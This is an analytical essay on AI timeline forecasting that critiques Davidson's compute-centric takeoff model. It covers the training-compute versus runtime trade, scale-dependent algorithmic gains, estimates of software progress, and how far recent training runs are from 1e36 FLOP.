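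Checkers also make mistakes. If a checker approves one in 1,000 wrong answers and a model finds the right answer once in 10,000 tries, the checker approves about ten wrong answers for each right one, and more tries don't improve that ratio. In this example, more attempts stop substituting for training compute once right answers are as rare as the checker's errors, after roughly three OOMs. This matches the reviewer's limit only because of the error rate chosen here, and a more accurate checker would raise the limit.

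More thinking therefore helps least on tasks where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one, such as choosing a company's strategy or judging whether a research question is worth several years of work. It also can't supply missing information, such as what the other side in a negotiation will accept or the result of a medical test. Some tasks, such as braking in an emergency, leave no time for it. A model can run many attempts in parallel, but a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last takes longer as it grows. The reviewer thinks AI may be better placed than brains to trade training for longer thinking, because computers process sequential steps much faster.

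AI research looks like one of the better cases for this trade. The reviewer points out that computers can sometimes verify code, and benchmarks make progress in machine learning fairly easy to measure. But researchers also need to run experiments, which use the same chips as the models doing the thinking. In Davidson's simulation, a shortage of compute for experiments can hold back software research no matter how many AIs work on it.

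AGI has to do about 100% of cognitive tasks, so the training run needed for full automation depends on the tasks where longer thinking can replace the least training compute. If longer thinking can cut the training requirement by three OOMs for programming but only one for management, full automation still needs a run within one OOM of the original requirement. The lower end of Davidson's range therefore seems more likely for the economy as a whole, and the upper end for AI research.

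### On or off by default

The reviewer read a version of the simulation with the trade switched off, and rated this a severe problem. They argued that the model should include the trade by default, with reasonable settings, because the results are very sensitive to it and developers will almost certainly make it in practice.

Davidson's results partly support this. Including the trade shortens his best-guess timeline by about five years, which would move full automation from 2044 to about 2039. In his other runs, changing the requirement moved the date by about two years per OOM, so five years is equivalent to lowering the requirement by about 2.5 OOMs, towards the top of his range of one to three. The trade matters less for takeoff speed, where the cap on it comes last among the seven inputs he lists as most important.

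The reviewer is right that the default should include the trade between training compute and longer thinking. Leaving it out assumes that longer thinking doesn't help, and OpenAI's maths result had already shown in 2023 that it does. Choosing a cap on the trade is harder, but three orders of magnitude for every kind of task is probably too high.

Whether Davidson's dates need adjusting for this trade depends on which result is used. His Monte Carlo, which gives a median date of 2043, seems to include the trade already, since he names the use of runtime compute as one of three reasons why that date is ten years earlier than the one from the biological anchors method. Subtracting another five years from 2043 would count the trade twice.

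### What it costs to run

Davidson counts a task only if it would be profitable for organisations to have AI do it, so a system that relies on long thinking can't be too expensive to run. With r = 1, a training run of 1e34 FLOP easily meets this condition. An hour of AGI-level work would cost about 36 cents, while average pay worldwide is roughly $7 an hour (about $50 trillion a year in earnings, spread over some 3.5 billion workers). At 1e33 FLOP the price rises to $36, which would still make it profitable to replace an AI researcher or a lawyer, but not most of the world's workers. With r = 2, the price reaches $36 after saving only two OOMs of training compute.

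These prices could be too high, because Davidson's simulation usually reaches AGI before anyone spends $1 trillion on a training run. If the same run needs a smaller budget, chips and algorithms must have improved further, which also makes the model cheaper to run. The prices could also be too low, because demand for chips could push chip prices back up once AI adds trillions of dollars to the economy, as the *Takeoff speeds report* notes.

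Davidson also allows that the first AI able to do a valuable task may be very expensive to run and become cheaper later. If so, he thinks tracking when automating a task becomes profitable is more meaningful than tracking when AI can first do it. Developers who rely on long thinking would probably go through a period when their models can do a task but cost too much to use widely. They pay for training once and for thinking every time someone uses the model, so as use grows, a larger training run that reduces the thinking needed starts to pay for itself. They can also use distillation, which Epoch AI describes as fine-tuning a smaller, cheaper model on the outputs of a more capable one. Long thinking would then bring the first automation of a task forward, most of all in AI research, where a few thousand expensive copies could be worth the money. Automation across the economy would wait for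 larger training runs or cheaper models.

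## Whether better algorithms can be counted as extra compute

The estimate of 1e36 FLOP depends on the assumptions that some finite amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, and that every later idea only reduces that amount by some factor. Davidson states both assumptions explicitly, and he expects developers to reach AGI by improving and scaling up methods within the current machine learning paradigm.

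### Could 2020 algorithms have reached AGI at any scale?

Yudkowsky's example of 2006 is a good reason for doubt. If 50 times the compute could not have made the methods of 2006 match the AI of 2021, the methods of 2020 might fail in the same way. Some sceptics of scaling think developers already have more compute and data than they know how to use, but still need one or two breakthroughs to build AI that can reason abstractly. If they are right, an estimate in FLOP doesn't measure what is missing. A new paradigm wouldn't necessarily need less compute. Deep learning has needed far more than Moravec expected human-level AI to need.

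The best argument that some finite amount of compute would have been enough comes from evolution, which produced human intelligence by trial and error. Experts in 2020 knew how to run evolutionary searches on computers, so with enough compute they could in principle have repeated the process. But the animals also needed an environment to live in, and Cotra's figure of 1e41 FLOP covers only their brains. So the argument shows that compute would have been enough when combined with a rich enough environment, which is weaker than the claim Davidson's model needs.

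Davidson allows for failure by assigning a 4% probability to training needing more compute than evolution used. Otherwise, he treats each new idea as reducing the compute needed. This is valid for any idea, however original, as long as the old method would eventually have reached the same result.

A better algorithm can't be counted as extra compute if the old one levels off before matching its performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain as the compute the old algorithm needs divided by the compute the new one needs for the same performance. They note that this ratio can be undefined if an algorithm stops improving, because no amount of compute would let it catch up.

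For example, suppose an old method's error rate falls towards 10% as compute grows, while a new method's falls towards zero. With compute x in some unit, let the error be 0.1 + 0.9 × x^(−0.2) for the old method and 0.9 × x^(−0.2) for the new one. The old method then needs 3 times as much compute to reach an error of 50%, 32 times as much to reach 20%, and 161,000 times as much to reach 11%, and it can never reach 10%. A researcher who compared the two in small experiments, with errors around 50%, would report a threefold saving and have no reason to suspect that the old method had a limit.

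Davidson estimates about a 6% chance of a large jump in AI progress around human level, meaning more than ten years of progress at the previous rate in one step. Replacing a method that had levelled off could look like such a jump. His simulation can produce one only by narrowing the effective FLOP gap.

### A multiplier that grows with scale

Even if 2020 algorithms would have been enough, a better algorithm might not save the same proportion of compute at every scale. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer argues that Davidson is wrong to multiply hardware by software, and that raising hardware to the power of software would be a better model.

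The reviewer's evidence comes from Droppo and Elibol's 2021 experiments on models of speech. They compared LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time, with transformers, the design behind today's language models. The error of both fell towards the same minimum, but the transformer's fell faster. Its excess error shrank with compute to the power −0.197 and the LSTM's to the power −0.167. The two were equally good at 3.5e18 FLOP, and setting their errors equal gives

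LSTM compute / 3.5e18 = (transformer compute / 3.5e18)^1.18

since 0.197 / 0.167 is 1.18. A transformer trained with 1e24 FLOP therefore matches an LSTM trained with about ten times as much. At 1e36 FLOP the advantage is about 1,400 times. A forecaster who measured it at 1e24 and assumed that it stayed constant would be wrong by a factor of about 150. The reviewer thinks that advances of this size might come every five to ten years, and that three more before AGI would raise the error to several million.

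The factor of 150 applies to a run of 1e36 physical FLOP, but Davidson's requirement is in effective FLOP, so a better algorithm can meet it with fewer physical FLOP. The next table shows how many physical FLOP are needed with an algorithm that overtakes the 2020 methods at 3.5e18 FLOP. The row for 1.18 uses the speech result, and the row for 1.39 uses the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured on text.

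| Power | Advantage at 1e24 FLOP | Physical FLOP needed if the advantage stays constant | Physical FLOP needed if it keeps growing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.18 | 10x | 1e35 | 2e33 |
| 1.39 | 130x | 8e33 | 1e31 |

In the 1.18 row, assuming a constant advantage overstates the physical compute by a factor of about 50. The error builds up gradually, with the advantage growing only 12-fold between 1e24 and 1e30 FLOP. These corrections are still large, and they all lower the physical compute that AGI would take, but the requirement in 2020 FLOP stays the same.

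Transformers date from 2017, so 2020 algorithms already include them, and the LSTM comparison can't be used to correct Davidson's number directly. The comparison matters only if researchers have made a similar advance since 2020 or will make one.

### Do the gains really depend on scale?

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters on web text. Excess error scaled with compute to the power of −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, gives the transformer an advantage of about 350 times.

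They then removed four improvements made to transformers since 2017, such as better ways of encoding word order. The exponent changed only from −0.093 to −0.089. Changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, also had little effect on it. All the improvements they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, gave less than a tenfold gain at small scale.

An earlier study by Ho and colleagues put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000 times. Gundlach and colleagues reach 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that comes from the move to transformers and a better split of compute between model size and data, both of which become more valuable as compute grows.

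Their extrapolation is fragile. The experiments reach only about 1e17 FLOP, and if the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860 times. The range becomes much wider when the same curves are extended over the reviewer's 12 orders of magnitude. The reviewer's factor of 150 becomes about 45,000, and changing the gap by 25% in either direction gives a range from about 1,500 to about three million. The experiments are good evidence that some gains grow with scale, but they can't establish how large those gains would be near 1e36 FLOP.

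More recent work has found both gains that stay constant with scale and gains that grow with it. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) compares a new architecture with a mixture-of-experts transformer, which uses only some of its parameters for each input. The new design reduces compute by a factor of 1.13 to 1.29. This factor shows no trend over four scales, and the two designs' exponents agree to three digits. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) studies models that process images without a separate vision component. Its fitted curves for models with and without that component cross at around 1e22 FLOP, so the simpler design would look worse in small tests and better only at large scale.

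Developers no longer take constant gains for granted. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its developers had to test every change to the pre-training recipe on a "scaling ladder", a series of runs of increasing size, to see whether the saving grew or shrank. They treat efficiency changes below 5% as noise. But a small trend could matter over a long extrapolation. The difference between −0.093 and −0.089, which Gundlach and colleagues consider very small, would add up to a factor of about 3.5 over 12 OOMs.

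The gains from separate improvements also don't simply multiply. The product of the individual gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured is 21.7 times, but the combined improvement was only 7.9 times. Multiplying the savings reported in many papers would therefore overstate how much software has improved.

### What counts as a 2020 algorithm?

The change in how developers split compute is awkward for Davidson because it happened just after his reference year. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022 the Chinchilla researchers showed that model size and data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the saving, which for runs above roughly 1e23 FLOP is approximately

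saving = 6.13e-12 × C^0.508

where C is the compute of the run that follows the 2020 rule. Their full formula gives a saving of 3.7 times at 1.3e22 FLOP and about 18 times at 1e24. At 1e36 it gives about 12 million. Taken literally, a 1e36 FLOP run that followed the 2020 rule would be no better than a 9e28 FLOP run that followed the 2022 one.

Earlier, with constant multipliers, choosing 2020 or 2022 as the reference year changed the requirement by a factor of 36 at most, whereas this discovery could change it by seven orders of magnitude.

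Davidson's estimate avoids most of the problem for two reasons. His hypothetical experts have time to experiment, and they would probably notice the mistake as soon as they trained larger models. Cotra's formula also gives a brain-sized model about two data points per parameter, far more than the 2020 rule would. The 1e36 figure therefore already assumes a sensible split between model size and data, so a forecaster shouldn't also count the better split as software progress since 2020. That would count the same discovery twice, overstating progress by a factor of roughly 18 for a run that would have taken 1e24 FLOP under the old rule.

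The reference algorithm also affects how fast software seems to improve. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers. A growth rate measured against the algorithms of 2012 may therefore be a poor guide to progress since 2020.

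Software progress may also depend on compute continuing to grow. The compute used to train notable models has increased about fourfold a year, and much of the measured software progress may come from using a few good ideas at larger scale. In Davidson's simulation, software improves with research effort, regardless of the size of the largest training run. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the simulation could understate software progress while training runs are growing quickly and overstate it once they stop growing. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls scale dependence only "weak evidence" against projecting future algorithmic progress from the past in its *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*.

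### Advances that change what a model does

All of these comparisons use prediction error, which measures the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning and tool use as poorly as it measures those from reinforcement learning. The reviewer explains this for chain of thought by arguing that a model that writes out its reasoning in effect draws on a different kind of text than it imitates by default.

Forecasters can still convert such an advance into compute with a different test. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that moving from conventional to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though reasoning models cost much more to run. The result depends on which tasks are tested. Giving a model a calculator might save an enormous amount of training on long multiplication but none on judging an essay. A multiplier measured on mathematics or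 programming will therefore probably overstate how far the advance lowers the compute requirement for AGI.

The simulation also handles late algorithmic advances poorly. Suppose AI can do 20% of tasks at 1e32 effective FLOP, as in Davidson's best guess, and a new reasoning technique then lets it do the rest with no more training compute. A user would represent this by lowering the requirement for full automation to 1e32 and shrinking the gap to almost nothing. But Epoch's code also uses the gap to set the requirements for easier tasks, so this change raises the compute needed for AI to do 5% of tasks from about 4e30 FLOP to 1e32.

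In the model, a discovery about the hardest tasks has therefore made the easiest ones about 27 times harder. This also delays the surge in AI investment by about three years in the simulation, because Davidson assumes the surge will start once AI can automate about 6% of tasks. Davidson can represent such a discovery as a saving in compute, but the rest of the model then gives misleading results.

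### Data and training environments

Davidson lists his model's lack of data and training environments (simulated or real settings where an AI can try tasks and get feedback) as a limitation. He thinks takeoff could be slower than the model predicts if good data and environments take a long time to build, or faster if they don't. He suggests that a fuller model might replace the effective FLOP gap with a "FLOP-data gap", which developers could cross with more compute or better data. Some of his analysis would carry over, since investment in data can rise and AI can automate some of the work, but he notes that the supply of high-quality data isn't already doubling every one to three years.

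The omission matters more now because much of what forecasters call software progress may come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 article, Patel and Han separate improvements in data from improvements in models. Their datasets range from OpenWebText, roughly 9 billion tokens of web pages popular on Reddit, similar to GPT-2's training data, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered with a trained classifier. They say that a naive reading of their result would credit most progress from 2019 to 2024 to data engineering. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most software progress might be due to better data, and notes that relaxing some common assumptions could change estimates of the speed of software progress by nearly an order of magnitude.

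Evidence is mixed on how much compute better data saves. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which one carefully built dataset was reportedly ten times as efficient as older ones, though most of the older ones were within a factor of three of each other. They also warn that prediction error is hard to compare across datasets because some text is easier to predict.

The transformer's advantage grew with scale, but the gain from better data could shrink. A small run can be trained entirely on the best text, while a very large one has to repeat that text or add worse text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* allows for this in its small tests by reducing the available data in proportion to the size of the run, so that each source is repeated about as often as in the final run. Without that adjustment, a forecaster who measures the gain in a small run may overstate it for a run near 1e36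 FLOP.

This makes the phrase "2020 algorithms" in the training requirement ambiguous. Davidson gives his experts more compute and a few years, but doesn't say whether they also get 2025 data. If not, their success would depend on how much data they could collect in that time. The problem is harder for reinforcement learning, because the experts would need environments covering nearly every kind of cognitive work. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning took off partly because of data. Pre-trained language models had become good enough to succeed at some tasks by default, so developers no longer had to hope that a model would first succeed by chance.

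A shortage of data could also delay AGI even if it needs little compute. AI might learn the easiest tasks from existing text, while progress on the rest waits for developers to collect examples of expert work. Investors might lose interest during the wait, and takeoff could be slow despite the low training requirement. Davidson's model can't easily produce this outcome, because only hardware, software and money limit the size of its training runs.

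Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a similar objection, that AI will need millions of examples of every job and that collecting them will take years or decades. It concludes that data shortages would slow rapid progress but not stop it. Even if that is right, a delay of a few years would shift the timeline about as much as changing the compute requirement by one or two OOMs does in Davidson's simulation.

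### When a single figure is good enough

Effective compute is a reasonable measure for comparing pre-training runs that use similar architectures and data and differ in size by a few orders of magnitude. Most improvements to transformers since 2017 seem to save about the same proportion of compute at each scale. Even an advance like that from LSTMs to transformers, with a power of 1.18, would introduce an error of only about a factor of 3.5 over three orders of magnitude. This is small compared with the uncertainty in the compute requirement.

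The figure is much less reliable for judging how close a particular training run is to 1e36. That comparison extrapolates a multiplier measured on small or medium runs across many OOMs, and may combine reductions in prediction error with gains from reasoning and reinforcement learning measured on other tests. An error of two or three OOMs would not be surprising. The forecaster should at least use a multiplier measured near the scale of the run, and leave out gains already included in the 2020 requirement.

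If 2020 methods level off below human ability, the requirement in 2020 FLOP is infinite and no multiplier can convert better algorithms into extra compute. A forecaster has to give that possibility its own probability. Davidson's cut from 10% to 4% is even harder to defend for this purpose, because evolution had an environment that his experts would have to build.

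## How far training runs have come since 2022

In July 2022 the largest training run, at about 3e24 FLOP, was 11.5 OOMs short of 1e36. Estimating the progress since then requires the physical compute of a recent run and a multiplier for software progress. Published estimates of physical compute are rough but good enough. Estimates of software progress differ so much that the remaining distance could be anywhere from four to nine OOMs.

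### The largest known run

As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5e26 FLOP, about 170 times as much as the biggest run of July 2022, or growth of 5.5x a year. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x.

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so most of these figures are inferences. Epoch AI estimated the compute for ByteDance's Doubao-pro by multiplying its parameter count by its dataset size, and rates the result as high-precision. It calls its figure of 1.5e26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 speculative, because it had to reason from the likely size of other models, and the true value could be anywhere from 5e25 to 2e26. Errors of this size hardly matter here, since a factor-of-two error in the Grok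 4 estimate would change the distance to 1e36 FLOP by only 0.3 orders of magnitude.

The age of the estimate matters more, because Grok 4 is probably no longer the largest training run. No public estimate seems to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 1e26 FLOP, and extending the trend in the number of such models gives around 30 by the start of 2027. If the compute used in the largest run kept growing 5x a year, it would reach about 6e27 FLOP by the end of 2026.

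Developers can afford more compute than they could in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But this spending also covers experiments and serving customers, so the totals don't show the size of any one training run.

### Three estimates of software progress

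The usual figure for software progress is about 3x a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, is the source of this figure. The compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every eight months, they found, a gain of 2.8x a year. The total gain since 2012 was an estimated 22,000 times. In other kinds of software, better algorithms have typically been worth a doubling of compute only every one to two years.

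*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, compares this figure with two others. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4x a year. In a separate study of model prices, Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3x by taking the fall in open models' prices and removing the part due to cheaper hardware. The agreement is limited evidence, because Amodei was guessing and prices depend mainly on the cost of running a model, not training it.

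Benchmark scores give a higher figure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated about 6x a year. Models max out most benchmarks within a year or two, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. The researchers therefore used 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, assuming that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

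They then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The researchers estimated k by comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, where the models differ in size but share the same algorithms and data. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed at that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

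This result depends heavily on k, which is based on only 12 models. Using the first Llama generation alone gives 5x a year, Llama 2 gives 4x and Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Llama 3.1 gives the highest figure because it has the lowest k, and the less capability compute adds, the more of the progress better algorithms must explain. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their range across the three generations is 1x to 50x. Their central estimate is 9x if they follow the models with the best algorithms for their compute instead of the most capable ones.

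The highest estimates are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They measure how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The median rate is 16x a year, well below the 60x in the title. The author expected about 20x for the following year, with an 80% confidence interval from 2x to 200x.

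### Why the estimates differ

Suppose a developer trains the best model in the world with 1e25 FLOP, and a year later a rival matches it with 1e24. Catch-up progress was tenfold that year, but this doesn't mean that a new run of 1e25 FLOP is worth 1e26 of the old kind. The rival knew that the goal was achievable and could train on text written by the first model, which let it benefit from the first developer's compute without adding that compute to its own total. It could also tune the smaller model to well-known benchmarks, or let the model reason for longer before answering. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their data because distillation adds compute that isn't counted in the final training run.

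The estimates also depend on how performance is measured. Benchmark scores capture the gains from reasoning and reinforcement learning, which prediction error largely misses, so one would expect 6x from benchmarks and 3x from prediction error even if both studies were perfectly accurate. The estimates are also uncertain because developers have improved their algorithms and enlarged their training runs at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which change produced a better model. The Llama comparison is an attempt to separate the two effects.

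For the largest run, the frontier rate is the appropriate one, because what matters is how much its FLOP are worth at that scale. A reasonable range is therefore 3x to 9x a year, though Epoch AI thinks 10x or more is possible. The catch-up rates are better treated as extreme cases, especially over several years. If 60x a year had held for three years, a developer in mid-2025 could have matched the best model of mid-2022 with 1.4e19 FLOP, a small fraction of what OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019.

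### Converting the run

The table converts Grok 4's 5e26 physical FLOP into effective FLOP, counting three years of software progress from mid-2022. The conversion treats better algorithms as a constant multiplier on compute, though there are doubts about this assumption. The first row uses the rate of software progress Davidson assumed.

| Software progress | Gain over three years | Effective compute of Grok 4 | OOMs left to 1e36 |
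| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 2.3x | 1.1e27 | 8.9 |
| 3x a year | 27x | 1.4e28 | 7.9 |
| 6x a year | 216x | 1.1e29 | 7.0 |
| 16x a year | 4,096x | 2e30 | 5.7 |
| 60x a year | 216,000x | 1.1e32 | 4.0 |

If software efficiency improved 3x a year, developers in three years covered a little under a third of the distance from 2022 training runs to the effective compute needed to automate all cognitive tasks, and most of that progress came from physical compute. If it improved 6x a year, software and physical compute contributed about equally.

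Counting from 2020, the year Davidson's definition specifies, adds two years of software progress and reduces the remaining distance to 6.9 OOMs at 3x a year and 5.4 OOMs at 6x. Counting from mid-2022 is safer in one respect, because it excludes the better split between model size and data that researchers published that spring, which the 1e36 figure already assumes. At 60x a year, counting from 2020 would put Grok 4 at 4e35 effective FLOP, less than half an OOM from AGI, which is another reason to doubt that rate.

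One critic questions whether the 1e36 figure belongs to any particular year. Cotra based her allowance for AI being less efficient than the brain on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment that Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* passes on, David Schneider-Joseph points out that most of these comparisons had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later. (He quotes an allowance of about 2.5 OOMs, though the compute per subjective second in Cotra's formula is only one OOM above her estimate for the brain.)

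He is right about that input, but the formula's data requirement comes from experiments on the neural networks of the time, so the estimate is at least partly tied to 2020. A forecaster who fully accepted the criticism would have no start date for counting software progress. Without any software progress, the gap between Grok 4 and 1e36 is 9.3 orders of magnitude.

OpenAI may have made it possible to estimate effective compute more directly. According to *AI #196*, an issue of the newsletter thezvi, by late November 2026 OpenAI had published how its pre-training perplexity had improved over time and called on others to do the same. Perplexity is another way of expressing prediction error. With a scaling law for one year's algorithms, a forecaster could convert a model's prediction error into effective compute without knowing the physical compute or the rate of software progress.

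The measurement would have to be very precise, though. The formula fitted to Chinchilla gives an excess error of 0.051 for a run of 1.4e28 effective FLOP and 0.037 for a run of 1.1e29. To tell 3x a year from 6x, the forecaster would need to know the error that no model can avoid to within about 0.01 and to test every model on the same text.

### What the 2020 and 2023 reports expected

In the February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that Cotra's and Davidson's dates were too late mainly because they underestimated software progress. He uses figures from John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6x a year, with about 1.3x coming from software. Crox, using Epoch AI's data and projections, puts the growth at 10.7x a year, which is 3.6x from physical compute multiplied by 3.0x from software. Over three years,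 effective compute would grow about 50x at the expected rate and about 1,200x at Crox's.

Software accounts for about three quarters of the difference on a logarithmic scale. Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper, but left out the trend towards longer training runs. Crox's 3.6x for physical compute is lower than the 5.5x between the largest runs of 2022 and 2025, perhaps because his numbers include projections for the next few years.

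Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition models released from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best such model of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this halving time to between two and three years, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI, which nobody had yet trained.

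Cotra's choice of evidence caused more of the error than her adjustment did. Without the adjustment, she would have used a halving every 16 months, or 1.7x a year, which is still well below 3x. Alexander explains that later research found rates of progress differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and that matching AlexNet was an easy one. Better evidence was available by 2022, even for image recognition. Epoch AI cites a study from that year by Erdil and Besiroglu that put progress in computer vision at 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5x) a year, with an 80% confidence interval of about 1.7x to 6x.

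Davidson knew his rate was low. He wrote that most measurements in specific domains showed software doubling every one to two years, and that a more aggressive assumption would bring AGI forward by two to five years. When discussing what happens after AGI, he wrote that software was already doubling roughly once a year. Software progress of 3x a year is also hard to reach in his model, which gives 1.25 doublings of software for each doubling of cumulative research spending. That spending would have to grow 2.4x a year, whereas Davidson expected growth of about 25% a year, and only after investors had recognised AI's potential.

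When effective compute grows faster, errors in the estimated training requirement shift the forecast date less. At 3.6x a year, effective compute takes 1.8 years to rise by one OOM, and at 10.7x it takes about one year. An error of three OOMs therefore used to shift the date by more than five years and now shifts it by about three. Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven OOMs apart, which is almost seven years of growth even at 10.7x. Alexander therefore exaggerates when he suggests that the differences between her horizon lengths hardly matter over the twelve or so OOMs that AI has to cross.

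With Crox's growth rates, Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030, and Alexander observes that this matches current expectations. The match doesn't support the 1e36 requirement, because a lower requirement with slower growth could also give 2030.

### What a run that falls short rules out

If a model trained with a given amount of effective compute isn't AGI, the requirement is probably higher than that amount. The models of late 2026 fall short of AGI. In November, Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Although the tasks came from one small research organisation, AGI has to handle nearly all cognitive tasks, so failing at ordinary research work is enough to rule a model out. The test may have been slightly too strict for Davidson's definition, which gives an organisation up to a year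 to adapt its workflows to the AI.

Suppose a forecaster's estimate of the requirement is a lognormal distribution with a median of 1e32 FLOP and a standard deviation of three OOMs, and training runs have now reached 1e30 effective FLOP without producing AGI. The largest run would be about that size at the end of 2026 if physical compute kept growing 5x a year and software 3x. The forecaster had put 25% of the probability below 1e30 and now has to remove it. The new median, which splits the remaining 75% in half, is close to 1e33, one OOM higher than before.

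The same cut-off barely changes a distribution with a median of 1e36 and the same spread. Only 2% of it lies below 1e30, so removing that part raises the median by less than 0.1 OOMs.

Faster software progress raises the cut-off because it means existing runs used more effective compute. The next table shows the distribution with a median of 1e32, cut off at Grok 4's effective compute.

| Software progress | Cut-off | New median requirement | OOMs from Grok 4 to the new median |
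| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3x a year | 1.4e28 | 2e32 | 4.2 |
| 6x a year | 1.1e29 | 4e32 | 3.6 |
| 16x a year | 2e30 | 1.3e33 | 2.8 |
| 60x a year | 1.1e32 | 1.1e34 | 2.0 |

Raising the assumed rate of algorithmic progress from 3x to 60x a year adds 3.9 OOMs to Grok 4's effective compute but shortens the remaining distance to AGI by only 2.2 OOMs. If algorithms have improved that fast, the simplest explanation for why so much effective compute hasn't produced AGI is that AGI requires more of it than slower progress would imply.

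A sharp cut-off is too severe, however, because the effective compute of a run is uncertain by an order of magnitude or more, and a real developer, unlike Davidson's hypothetical experts, may get only one or two attempts at a new scale. It would be better to lower the probability gradually around the cut-off, as Cotra did for the runs of 2020, which would raise the median by somewhat less. On the other hand, today's models fall short of AGI even with the help of long chains of reasoning, which the training requirement doesn't allow for.

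### What fast progress per OOM implies

AI systems have also become much more capable with each OOM, which suggests that the requirement is lower than 1e36. The most common evidence for these gains is METR's measurements of task length. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems in February 2026 were about to be able to complete tasks that take a person a day. Several proposals for a lower requirement are based on this kind of progress.

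The work of Ho and colleagues allows a rough estimate. They found that a model's capability score predicts METR's time horizon fairly well (an R² of 0.85), according to

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Grok 4's score of 2.51 gives a horizon of about 1.8 hours. With k at 0.168, one more OOM of effective compute adds 0.39 to the score, which makes the horizon about four times as long. Nobody knows what horizon AGI would need. For illustration, suppose it is a month of full-time work (167 hours) or a year (2,000 hours). The requirements below, in 2022 FLOP, start from Grok 4's effective compute and pair each value of k with its matching rate of software progress.

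| Source of k | k | Software progress | Horizon gain per OOM | Requirement for a one-month horizon | Requirement for a one-year horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4x a year | 5.5x | 1.5e31 | 4e32 |
| Average of three generations | 0.168 | 6x a year | 4.2x | 1.6e32 | 9e33 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x a year | 2.8x | 1.1e35 | 3e37 |

The average gives a requirement two to four orders of magnitude below 1e36. But 1e36 is well within the range for Llama 3.1, and choosing a different four models changes the answer more than choosing a year instead of a month.

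The formula also has to be extrapolated a long way, because a one-year horizon is about 1,000 times as long as Grok 4's. Measurements from 2026 can't yet test it at that length, since METR said in May that its tasks don't give reliable results above 16 hours. The horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, which is a lower standard than a professional's. Ho and colleagues also warn that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. The two models that lead Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which uses the same method, were among those that failed its employee test, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a model can do the job.

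Forecasters also have to avoid counting the speed-up in benchmark scores since April 2024 twice. They can treat it as faster software progress, which raises the effective compute of recent runs and leaves the requirement unchanged. Or they can keep the old rate of software progress and conclude that each OOM now brings more ability, which lowers the requirement.

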